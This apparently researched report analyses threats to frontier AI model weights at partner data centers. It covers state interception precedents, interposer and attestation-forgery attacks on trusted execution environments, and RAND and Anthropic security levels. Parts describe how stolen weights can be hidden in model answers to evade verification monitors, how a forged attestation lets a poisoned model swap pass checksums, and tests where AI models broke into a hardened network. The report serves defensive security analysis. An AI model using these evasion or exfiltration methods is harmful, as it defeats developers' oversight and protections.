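### What OVH had to do

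According to Computer Weekly's *Secrecy around EncroChat cryptophone hack breaches French constitution court hears*, the court in Lille ordered OVH not to do anything that would affect EncroChat's network infrastructure, virtual machines or IP addresses during the operation. The court also ordered OVH to redirect data from EncroChat's servers to police equipment. Albrecht and colleagues write that this second order was meant to affect only software updates. The court gave Gandi, which manages internet domain names, a similar order to redirect traffic.

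OVH's only known role was to change its network. No published account describes its technicians opening a server. OVH also couldn't freely warn its customer, because revealing details of the capture device is a crime, according to *L'enquête EncroChat en France* (2020), a French statement published by Eurojust, the EU's judicial cooperation agency.

The judge had approved one month of data capture on January 30, but the Cour de cassation later ruled that the month began only when the capture started, on April 1. In 2025 the same court held that the operation wasn't mass surveillance because it was limited to EncroChat's users, even though it covered all of them. Both rulings appear in Lannier's *EncroChat* (2026), a history of the litigation. The European Court of Human Rights never decided whether the hacking was proportionate. It rejected the two prisoners' complaints because they hadn't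 first used the remedies available in France.

### How long EncroChat failed to notice

Installing the capture tool interrupted EncroChat's service. Large resellers asked the company's technicians what had happened and passed the explanation on to customers, while the police read their messages. OVH's Roubaix data center also had an outage in the last days of March, which OVH blamed on a faulty router. Albrecht and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was related to the operation. Users put up with the interruptions, which matters because fitting an interposer also requires a shutdown.

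In May, users complained that they could no longer wipe their phones remotely. EncroChat investigated, found the malware and sent out a fix, but the malware returned almost immediately. On the night of June 12, the company told its customers to get rid of their phones. That was 72 days after the capture began and about 17 months after investigators first copied the servers.

Even then, EncroChat misjudged the compromise, telling customers that it had lasted about 30 minutes and that governments had seized its domains. It didn't mention copied servers. By late May, the police had already collected nearly 100 million messages.

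### Sky ECC and a server's memory

Sky ECC, a larger service of the same kind, also had its servers at OVH in Roubaix. It had about 170,000 users, according to *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation* (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023). Computer Weekly reports that police attached a "man-in-the-middle" server to Sky ECC's infrastructure there and used it to intercept messages and encryption keys. Such a server relays traffic between two parties while each believes it is communicating directly with the other.

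By mid-February 2021 the police could follow about 70,000 users. They shut the service down on March 9, having intercepted about a billion messages.

According to Dutch court judgments, a French judge first allowed interception at Sky ECC's servers in France in June 2019, more than 20 months before the shutdown. Dutch technicians then developed a way to copy the working memory of one of these servers without taking it offline, according to the same judgments.

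That technique is the closest known parallel to an interposer attack. A server's memory contains the keys it is using, so a host that lets investigators copy the memory gives them far more than an encrypted disk would. The method isn't public, so it could have used software, hardware or both. Software would have been enough on a server without a TEE.

Defendants are still contesting the evidence. In September 2025 the Cour de cassation asked the EU's Court of Justice whether France gives people in other EU countries an effective way to challenge it, according to Computer Weekly.

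### The expired certificate at jabber.ru

In October 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for the open messaging protocol XMPP, received a notice that one of its certificates had expired. The Record reports that none of the certificates on the server had expired. The expired one appeared only on one port that users connected to.

Someone had put a proxy between jabber.ru's users and its servers, which it rented from the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode in Germany. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023), a report by a pseudonymous researcher who helped investigate, describes how the proxy worked. The attacker obtained several new certificates for jabber.ru from Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically after checking that the applicant controls the domain, typically by contacting the server at that address. Someone who controls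 the network in front of the server can answer in its place. The proxy could then present a valid certificate to users, decrypt their traffic so the attacker could read it, and encrypt it again for the real server.

The interception might have continued for much longer if the attacker had not forgotten to renew one certificate. An article on Vulners (2023) gives July 21 as the earliest confirmed date and April 18 as the estimated start, so the interception lasted between three and six months.

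The victims found no sign that anyone had broken into their servers, and the evidence pointed to traffic being redirected within the hosting companies' own networks. The accounts of who ordered this are inferences. The investigators assumed that German police had required both companies to cooperate, and they were still waiting for an adequate answer when they published. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also considers the German state the likely culprit, but points out that the companies could have voluntarily agreed to a foreign request. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* doesn't rule out a break-in at the two hosting companies.

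A German order is the best explanation, because the same interception took place at two separate companies in one country, and an intruder would have had to break into both networks. But no authority is publicly known to have confirmed such an order. If the order existed, neither host told its customer, and neither needed to touch the customer's machine.

### Taps at the carriers

In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, documents about a locked room in AT&T's Folsom Street building in San Francisco. AT&T had built the room, known as Room 641A, in 2003. Optical splitters on another floor copied the light passing through AT&T's internet cables and sent the copy into the room, where equipment analyzed the traffic. According to Klein, only technicians cleared by the NSA could enter. His own work included connecting circuits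 to the splitters.

The foundation supported a lawsuit against AT&T, but in 2008 Congress retroactively protected phone companies from such suits, and the courts dismissed the case.

Klein's account shows that technicians can do this kind of work without knowing its purpose. He did ordinary cabling and only gradually worked out what it was for. A work order to fit an unfamiliar part in a server could look just as routine, particularly if the employer supplied the part. Such arrangements still risk exposure, because an employee who works out the purpose can keep the paperwork and talk years later.

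In October 2013 the Washington Post used documents from Edward Snowden to report that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping the private cables between data centers belonging to Google and Yahoo. Google encrypted the connection between its users and its front-end servers, but it sent much of the data between its own data centers unencrypted. The agencies collected this data outside the United States through a telecommunications company, without entering a Google data center. According to one NSA document, the collection produced about 181 million new records in 30 days.

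Google had already begun encrypting those links and sped up the work. Encryption is a good defense against this kind of tap. Neither tap would have reached data in a server's memory.

### What a visit with a warrant looks like

Matt Swenson, who headed a cyber division at Homeland Security Investigations, a US agency, told Data Center Dynamics that officers usually arrive with a search warrant for a particular server, and the provider finds the machine for them. The officers copy the data and take the copy away. Swenson said his agency does this "fairly regularly" and that most large companies are very cooperative.

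Officers on such a visit have permission to handle the machine and a staff member to show them where it is, both of which an interposer attacker lacks. The tenant needn't be present. If the warrant came with a secrecy order, the tenant might notice only a short outage or nothing.

On other visits, police take the servers away. In July 2025 police took seven servers from a data center in Cheltenham, England, in an investigation of illegal television streaming, BeBeez (2025) reports. In a similar case, officers shut down servers on site and seized ten, worth about £75,000 each, according to Advanced Television's *Manchester* (2026). In November 2025 Dutch police announced that they had seized about 250 servers from data centers in The Hague and Zoetermeer, which took thousands of virtual servers offline.

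Raids can also take servers from companies that are not under investigation. In 2006, about 65 Swedish officers entered a Stockholm data center to take down the file-sharing site Pirate Bay. They also took servers belonging to other companies, including a Russian opposition news agency and a British host of game servers. A developer in a shared building could lose machines the same way. It should stop trusting the attestation keys of any seized machine, even if the police later return it.

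| Case | What the state reached | The operator's part | How long it stayed secret | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | Stored virtual machines, then phones | Redirected traffic under court order | About 17 months from the first copy | Users complained about a broken function |
| Sky ECC | Traffic, keys and a technique for copying a server's memory | Interception server attached at its site | More than 20 months | Police ended the operation |
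| jabber.ru | Traffic | Traffic redirected in its network; who did it is unconfirmed | Three to six months | The attacker let a certificate expire |
| Room 641A | Traffic | Built the room | About three years | A retired technician |
| Google's links | Traffic between data centers | A carrier gave access | Unknown | Leaked documents |
| Police seizures | Whole servers or copies of their data | Finds the machine | Often not secret | The tenant loses the server |

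Nobody discovered any of the secret operations by inspecting a server. EncroChat came closest, but it found the malware on its phones. The operators also mostly kept quiet. OVH's customers didn't learn of the orders from OVH, and Klein spoke only after he had left AT&T.

### How a protected model differs

None of these operations had to defeat a TEE. French police could copy EncroChat's virtual machines because OVH's systems could read the disks, and the Sky ECC technique produced useful data because the memory was readable. A host that received the same orders for a model protected by a TEE could supply the encrypted weight file and a copy of encrypted memory, but it would not have the key.

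Altering software through updates, as was done to EncroChat's phones, would also be harder on a protected server. The phones ran the altered software without raising an alert, but a protected server running altered code would fail attestation unless the attacker had stolen an attestation key.

Spying on a messaging service requires continued access, because people write new messages every day. EncroChat's attackers needed months, and the longer they stayed, the more likely users were to notice a fault. The long periods in the table show how patient a host and a government can be, but stealing model weights could take only a day, because the thief needs just the encrypted file and one successful key release.

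The legal justification would be weaker too. French judges approved the capture of every user's data because they considered EncroChat a tool for criminals. It would be much harder to persuade a judge that everything on a frontier developer's server was evidence of crime. A government that wanted the weights for itself would more likely use its intelligence powers, which in some countries don't require a judge's approval.

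A developer is also better able to complain than EncroChat, which hid its owners and sold its phones through clandestine resellers. A large AI company can hire lawyers and ask its own government to protest, but only once it learns that something has happened.

The first step in Roubaix would need the least change to be used against an AI developer. A government could order a host to copy the developer's encrypted weights and the associated virtual machines, then spend a year studying the key server's rules for whom to trust. The weights would stay unreadable during that time, but the developer might never learn of the copy. If the government later obtained the key by any means, it could decrypt its copy without returning to the data center.

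## Would any of these attackers choose an interposer over an easier route?

Few of these attackers would choose an interposer, because hacking a developer or bribing its staff is usually easier than tampering with a server's memory and can yield the same weights. An interposer makes sense for an attacker who already controls the building and cannot use the easier routes. Such an attacker is much more likely to be a government than a thief.

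### The attackers compared

The table assumes a server with plug-in memory, a model running in a TEE, and a key server in the developer's own building.

| Attacker | Physical custody | Host software control | Time | Skill | Chance of discovery | Motive | Would they choose an interposer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone technician | Yes: he opens servers to repair them | No login, but he can start his own software on a machine under repair | Hours, during a long repair | Can fit the device, probably can't run the attack | Medium: the ticket has his name on it | Money, but he needs a buyer | Unlikely |
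| Technician and administrator | Yes, through the technician | Yes, through the administrator | Hours, and they can arrange the repair | Enough, if someone supplies tools and training | Medium to high: either can confess, and both leave records | Money, ideology or pressure from a state | Possible, mostly as recruits |
| Criminal intruder | Brief, if he gets past the guards | Only by hacking the host as well | Minutes, too few for a restart and a recording | Good at burglary or at hacking, rarely both | High: alarms, and a server that goes down | Money | Very unlikely |
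| Neighboring tenant | No: the rack has its own lock | No: each tenant runs its own servers | None at the target machine | Varies; a state's front company could bring experts | High: no excuse for opening the rack | Spying | Unlikely, except by recruiting a contractor |
| Supplier or shipper | Yes, before delivery | Partly, through altered firmware | Hours or days, away from the cameras | High in a factory or state workshop, low for a driver | Low for copying a key, which leaves no device | Money for thieves, spying for a state | Possible with a state behind it |
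| Compelled operator | Yes: it runs the building | Yes, if it also runs the cloud | As long as the order lasts | Its own staff, or specialists the government sends | Low: secrecy laws bind it, though staff may leak | None of its own | Possible |
| Host state acting itself | Yes, by legal entry or through a company it owns | Only through the cloud provider, a recruit or hackers, unless it owns the cloud | Months or years | High: it has specialists | Low on its own territory | The model, and users' conversations | The most likely |

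A lone technician already has the access that the other attackers would pay for, and he may be able to extract a server's attestation key while the server is under repair. To profit from the key, he also needs the encrypted weight file, a connection to the developer's key server and a buyer for a stolen frontier model. A technician who can get all three is probably working for someone else.

An administrator solves the software problem for the person installing the interposer. But on some servers the administrator could carry out the attack alone, so there would be no need to recruit both.

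Criminals who can hack the host from home have no reason to visit, and burglars do better by reselling the GPUs.

A compelled operator is the only attacker in the table that may not want to succeed, and its lawyers may look for a way to refuse. A host state can take servers by force. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, states that Myanmar's army sent soldiers into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. But seizing a server that holds a protected model doesn't give the state the decrypted weights, so a state that wants those has to work quietly.

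### Why the threat may be small

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. This is good evidence that strangers would struggle to reach Google's servers, but it is little evidence about technicians, or about a hall that a young cloud company rents abroad.

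The provider's reputation is a second protection. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to prove that a protected virtual machine runs in a known provider's data center. This helps only if the provider itself won't tamper with the hardware, and the paper assumes that the provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack.

That assumption is reasonable for the management of a large cloud company. It doesn't cover a technician who takes a bribe, because he wouldn't bear the lost revenue. A company under a secret order can't refuse on commercial grounds, and a state-owned operator may put the state's interests first. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX also have AI models of their own, so when they host a rival's weights they aren't the "disinterested" third party that the paper describes.

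The number of people who would have to know also counts against a company-wide plot. The essay on physical integrity quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of talking, the chance that a secret gets out is

1 − 0.95^n

for n people. That is about 10 percent for two people and 64 percent for 20. The argument therefore works well against a scheme that needs lawyers, managers and several shifts of staff. It works badly against a technician and an administrator, who could do the job by themselves. Governments have also kept larger groups quiet for years, as AT&T's secret room showed.

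### Why it may be real

The low price of the equipment, now under $1,000, mainly affects who can practice. Anyone after a model worth billions could already have afforded the older $170,000 setup. With the cheaper equipment, attackers can buy the type of server they are targeting, rehearse at home until the work is quick, and throw the equipment away afterward.

Even the development cost is modest for a state. RAND notes that intelligence services reuse the capabilities they build, so each further operation costs them much less than the first. An agency that designed a DDR5 board small enough to leave in a closed server could reuse the design in any building it could enter.

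An interposer attack leaves some software traces, because the restart and the changes to the host's operating system create records. An administrator who is part of the plot can explain those records away.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, answers the objection that these attacks need physical access by saying that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly that. Intel and AMD disagree, but many customers bought the technology for that protection. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

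A state has also chosen the physical route when it could not reach its target over the internet. The computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the Stuxnet operation against the plant set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB device. The attackers also compromised five suppliers. Recruiting a technician who already works in the data center would take much less effort.

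The argument that interposers pose little threat is convincing for ordinary criminals but much weaker for governments, which have the patience and the specialists, and can sometimes order the guards to open the door.

### Easier routes to the same weights

Nobody needs an interposer on a server without a TEE. An American agency could instead order the cloud provider to hand over stored data, including the weights if the provider can read them. The essay on physical integrity suggests using a national security letter, a demand for records that comes with a gag order, but these letters cover only certain records, such as subscriber details.

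Attackers could also go through the developer's own people. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Both leaks appear to have started with people who had authorized copies, so no hardware protection would have helped.

RAND also says that recruiting insiders is less risky than it sounds, because the recruiter can hide whom he works for and invent a cause to suit the employee. He might tell an engineer who worries about the pace of AI that the theft would slow AI development.

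A developer can reduce this risk by limiting who can read the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI labs doesn't require direct read access to a full frontier model. If only a handful of people have that access, an attacker has fewer insiders to recruit, which makes attacking the servers relatively more attractive.

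An attacker who breaks in remotely doesn't have to recruit anyone or visit the data center. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important American networks for months or years without detection, according to IAPS. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests in which two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into the institute's hardened test network in every completed run. If such models become widely available, remote attacks will get cheaper, but visiting a server room will not.

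A TEE should stop a remote intruder from reading the weights on a server he has taken over, unless the TEE has a flaw that software can exploit. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports such a flaw in AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives its attestation key by repeatedly hashing its own secret seed, with fewer rounds for newer firmware, so old firmware can't compute a newer version's key. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version.

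Shen and Qin used a firmware flaw, which AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses that hold secrets from being read but not properly from being written, and they used that gap to recover the seed. With the seed, they could forge an attestation for any firmware version.

The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which he can do through the server's remote management controller without opening the machine. An administrator of a Milan server therefore doesn't need a technician or an interposer. The attack code is public, so a developer should refuse to release keys to Milan processors at all.

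Another software attack, BadAML, uses the tables a host provides to describe its hardware to a virtual machine. The tables can contain code, which the protected machine's operating system runs with access to encrypted memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP, according to the essay on physical integrity. Intel's TDX can include these tables in its attestation if the cloud provider sets it up correctly, which would let a developer notice a change.

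The same essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the secrets used to derive each processor's keys. If they do, a government with power over the chipmaker, most obviously the United States, where both companies are based, could get an attestation key without physical access to a server.

A sensible attacker would try most of these routes before an interposer, but a large intelligence service wouldn't have to choose. AI Frontiers describes an adversary with a thousand people who hack, recruit staff and tamper with hardware at the same time. For such a service, an interposer becomes the main project only if the developer has fixed its software and protected its staff.

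### How RAND rated physical attacks

In 2024, after interviewing 32 experts, RAND scored 38 ways of attacking a developer from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Method | Amateur, $1,000 | Professional hacker, $10,000 | Crime group ($1 million) or insider | Standard state operation, $10 million | Top-priority state operation, $1 billion |
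|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a device's physical protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Compromising services and equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

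An interposer attack fits best in the table's top row, which covers the hardest method. RAND thought that probably only large organizations would develop the expertise for such attacks. University teams have since carried them out with secondhand parts, so the score of 1 for crime groups and insiders now looks too low for this technique, although getting to the machine is still as hard as it was.

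The scores also overstate the gap between physical and digital methods. For the digital methods, RAND assumed an average technology company with ordinary security, and a frontier developer should be harder to hack. For methods that target a particular defense, such as a protected chip, it assumed the defense was in place.

The experts disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and recruitment than about hacking. The scores also mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that developers in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically would have a significantly harder time, and a developer with servers in such a country is in that position.

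RAND has since published a second rating in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which asked 20 experts about the theft of research methods. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal something in conversation. That worry about conversation applies less to model weights, because nobody can leak a weight file by talking. The experts also considered tampering with the hardware supply chain much harder for low-budget attackers than tampering with software. The main workshop took place in May 2025, four months before the first of the new interposer attacks appeared, so the scores probably don't reflect them.

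### Getting the weights out

To get the model, a thief with a stolen attestation key still has to bring together the weight file, its decryption key and a machine he controls.

A host already has the encrypted file on its own drives. An attacker at home could buy a drive from a contractor, but if the developer spreads the file over several drives, he would need all of them. He could also pass his machine off as one of the developer's and hope the developer's distribution system sends it the weights.

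Anyone who decrypts a model with a trillion weights inside the data center has to move two terabytes of data, at two bytes per weight. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry that in under half an hour. AI Frontiers notes that copying such files is trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

A developer can slow theft over the network by capping how much data leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network. Text compresses well, so customers can still get their answers under a tight cap.

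Thieves can compress data too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts he controls. The theft takes

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model, c the compression factor, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of that data that can hide stolen bits. If the developer has a chance p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

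Suppose the thief can smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day and the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take 200 days and succeed about 13 percent of the time. Compressing the model 16-fold would cut the theft to 12.5 days and raise the chance of success to about 88 percent.

Sixteen-fold compression looks achievable. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about 14-fold smaller than at 16 bits. After extra training to repair it, the model lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard test. They also suggest that a much larger model might shrink 160-fold, but this is less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

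*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers check for hidden data by running the same request on a trusted server and comparing the answers. Honest servers also differ slightly because of rounding, so a patient thief can hide data in those differences. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore adds up weak evidence over many answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The paper tests this method on four models, including against a thief who hides data only where two words were almost equally likely.

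None of these network defenses stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so Brown and colleagues leave physical insiders out of their calculations. A traffic cap also does nothing against an operator that controls the equipment enforcing it. IAPS warns that weights can leave over the management network, which administrators use to control the machines and which a cap on customer traffic may not cover.

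The buyer then needs enough chips to run the model. States and large companies can meet that requirement, but few others can, so a technician acting alone has very few people to sell to.

### Changing a model instead of stealing it

Some attackers may prefer to alter a model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever it recognizes an American government project. They consider states the most likely to try this and criminals much less likely, because theft and ransom pay better.

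An interposer is a poor tool for editing weights, since it can't reach the GPU's memory and the encrypted link to the GPU detects changes. Scrambling data in the processor's memory could crash a server or spoil its output, but a developer would soon notice.

A forged attestation would be more useful because it makes a model swap possible, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and runs it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short fingerprints that change if any of the weights change. But a machine has to compute the checksum, and one with a forged attestation can report the right value while running the wrong model.

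The attacker would probably need the real weights first to make a convincing replacement, so a swap would usually follow a theft. The swap would also affect only the customers whose requests go to that site. Poisoned training data, by contrast, reaches every copy of a model, and an attacker can plant it by publishing text on the open web. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of poisoning the main danger.

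A host state could still have a reason to alter the model on its own territory, where the users may include its citizens, foreign companies and other governments. Comparing answers with those of a trusted server would also help detect this, since a different model gives different answers. But if the poisoned version misbehaves only on rare requests, the developer would detect it only by happening to check one of those requests.

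## What security do developers and governments require of partner sites?

Contracts between developers and hosts set most of the requirements for protecting developers' servers, because the law requires little and no finished standard exists for AI data centers. These contracts are mostly secret. The closest thing to a shared measure is RAND's scale of five security levels, which ranks systems by how strong an attacker they should withstand.

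### RAND's five levels

RAND defined the levels in its 2024 report on model weights. Each level matches one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists only the measures that concern buildings, people and suppliers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access | Staff | Hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center | Basic security training | Modern devices with built-in protections |
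| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, authorized people only, a log of visitors | Regular training | Review of suppliers' security |
| 3 | Crime groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; searches for intruders and unauthorized devices | Insider threat program | Security-minded buying; suppliers as secure as the developer |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards, a log of every entry, no devices near the weights | Advanced insider threat program, occasional integrity tests | Code audits for the hardware in use |
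| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone inside, routine and rigorous device inspections | Protection for people who handle sensitive material | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. This is a large gap for a partner site, because repair technicians are insiders with tools. Level 3 is the first level meant to stop them.

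The searches at level 3 could well find a logic analyzer wired to an open server. They would miss an interposer, a board that sits under a memory module, unless the searchers opened the machines, so the device inspections at level 5 are closer to what is needed to detect one.

At level 4, RAND adds confidential computing, which means running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Its experts disagreed on much else but overwhelmingly backed this as the next step. They gave that advice in 2024, before researchers published the cheap interposer attacks.

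Level 4 is still useful despite those attacks, because RAND calls for four independent layers of security there, and eight at level 5, in case some fail. In a partner's building, however, the operator may hire the guards, keep the entry logs and screen the technicians. A burglar would have to get past each of these separately, but they amount to a single layer if the operator is acting under a government order.

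RAND wrote its security measures for AI companies to apply to their own systems. A developer that rents data center space has to persuade each host to apply many of them.

Levels 4 and 5 are less settled than the table suggests. Some experts thought the level 3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its lists as guidance, not as a compliance scheme, so a developer that says it is "at level 3" is giving its own opinion.

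In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, while a few might have started on level 4 and some were far behind. She added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, a practice RAND rules out at level 2. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old, but better figures are hard to find because developers don't publish their levels.

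### A data center built for level 5

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 unachievable. It believed off-the-shelf products couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It wanted weights kept on a completely isolated network except when the model was serving users. In May 2025 Thiergart still called it an open question whether a developer could run inference at level 5.

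RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) describes a facility, purpose-built for running trained models, that companies could build today with proven technology. The facility is still a plan, and RAND recommends that companies begin with detailed designs and prototypes.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode that carries requests in cannot carry weights out, but the model's answers still have to leave, and a thief would try to hide stolen weights in that outgoing traffic. RAND therefore wants mathematical proof that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as intended. It also wants components with as few features as possible, because an attacker might exploit any extra feature.

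The facility's security has substantial drawbacks. Its limited connectivity would make it a poor fit for AI agents that need to browse the web or work in a customer's systems. Its software is fixed, so engineers couldn't keep adjusting the programs that run the model, and repairing a newly discovered flaw might take longer.

Restricting physical access conflicts with repairs, because technicians in a large cluster have to open servers every day. The operator of a secure site could escort every technician, or leave broken machines in place and buy more spares. Either would cost money, but leaving machines unrepaired would also remove the best pretext for opening a server to fit an interposer.

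RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that their constraints make them unsuitable for general use. The rented data halls that serve ordinary customers will need less strict security requirements.

IAPS argues that building security features into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them once it is finished, and that some features must be included from the start. Anthropic has the opportunity to do this in the buildings its partners are developing for it, but much less opportunity when it rents existing servers for a few months.

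### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic runs its models with many partners, including direct competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter security measures are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

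Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4) in two cases. The first is a model that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that is a plausible cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the second threshold, based on the progress it expects rather than on its current models.

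The company's own plans are looser. For the weapons case, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard. For automated research, it promises ambitious research projects on security and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI will search for suspicious behavior. These logs might well expose a dishonest engineer, but they wouldn't record a technician in Texas removing a memory module.

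In May 2025, Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats ASL-3 must resist, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for states.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past those safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. Second, it thought relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. The second reason doesn't apply at a partner site, where the host and its contractors choose who opens the servers and Anthropic may not know how many people that is.

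Anthropic recommends much stricter security for the industry as a whole. Once AI can automate research, even malicious insiders with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation mentions contractors, but it concerns people who use or modify models, not people who repair servers.

Anthropic's policy doesn't mention partner sites and sets no requirements for a host's building, technicians or spare parts. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could insist on strict terms, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because Anthropic may remove details about its partners from the Risk Reports it publishes.

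An older document, Anthropic's October 2024 non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, is more concrete. Anthropic planned to sweep its premises for surveillance equipment, hire people to test its physical security and buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers. The purchasing rule didn't cover servers. Anthropic also planned regular audits of its cloud environments, but these were meant to find faulty settings and wouldn't reveal an altered machine.

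Anthropic has also weakened the promise behind the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, unless it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

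### What the law requires

*Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, finds that the United States has no comprehensive framework for data centers. Separate rules cover foreign investment, personal data, exports and supply chains. Most of these rules protect something other than model weights.

The export rules are the most consequential. They control advanced chips, powerful servers and some technology for training models, and they restrict other exports depending on who will use the goods and for what. A company can break them by ignoring signs that misuse is highly probable. The rules are meant to keep computing power away from certain customers, and an operator could follow all of them without checking a server's memory slots for tampering.

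Complying with export controls may work against the developer. Morgan Lewis advises companies to monitor customers' activity and their use of the infrastructure over time. A bill before Congress would give regulators more authority over remote access to controlled chips and raise the civil penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An operator facing such penalties has good reason to find out what its tenants are running, but a developer worried about its host wants the host to see as little as possible.

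In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended U.S. export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions, such as keeping weights on separate servers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

The Commerce Department can also restrict technology from countries it considers a threat, and it had indicated that it was preparing supply chain rules for data centers. IAPS had recommended such rules to discourage the use of Chinese components. By June 2026 Commerce hadn't issued a draft, and Morgan Lewis considered it unclear whether the department still intended to. The department can still use its general powers, but a developer can't assume that anyone in government has reviewed the parts in its host's servers.

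The US government may review foreign investments in American data center businesses, which could include GIC's planned stake in Theseus Infrastructure. Such a review covers ownership and wouldn't normally determine who may open a server rack.

The published terms of the chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also leave unclear what physical security partner sites must have, since they mostly concern keeping the chips away from China.

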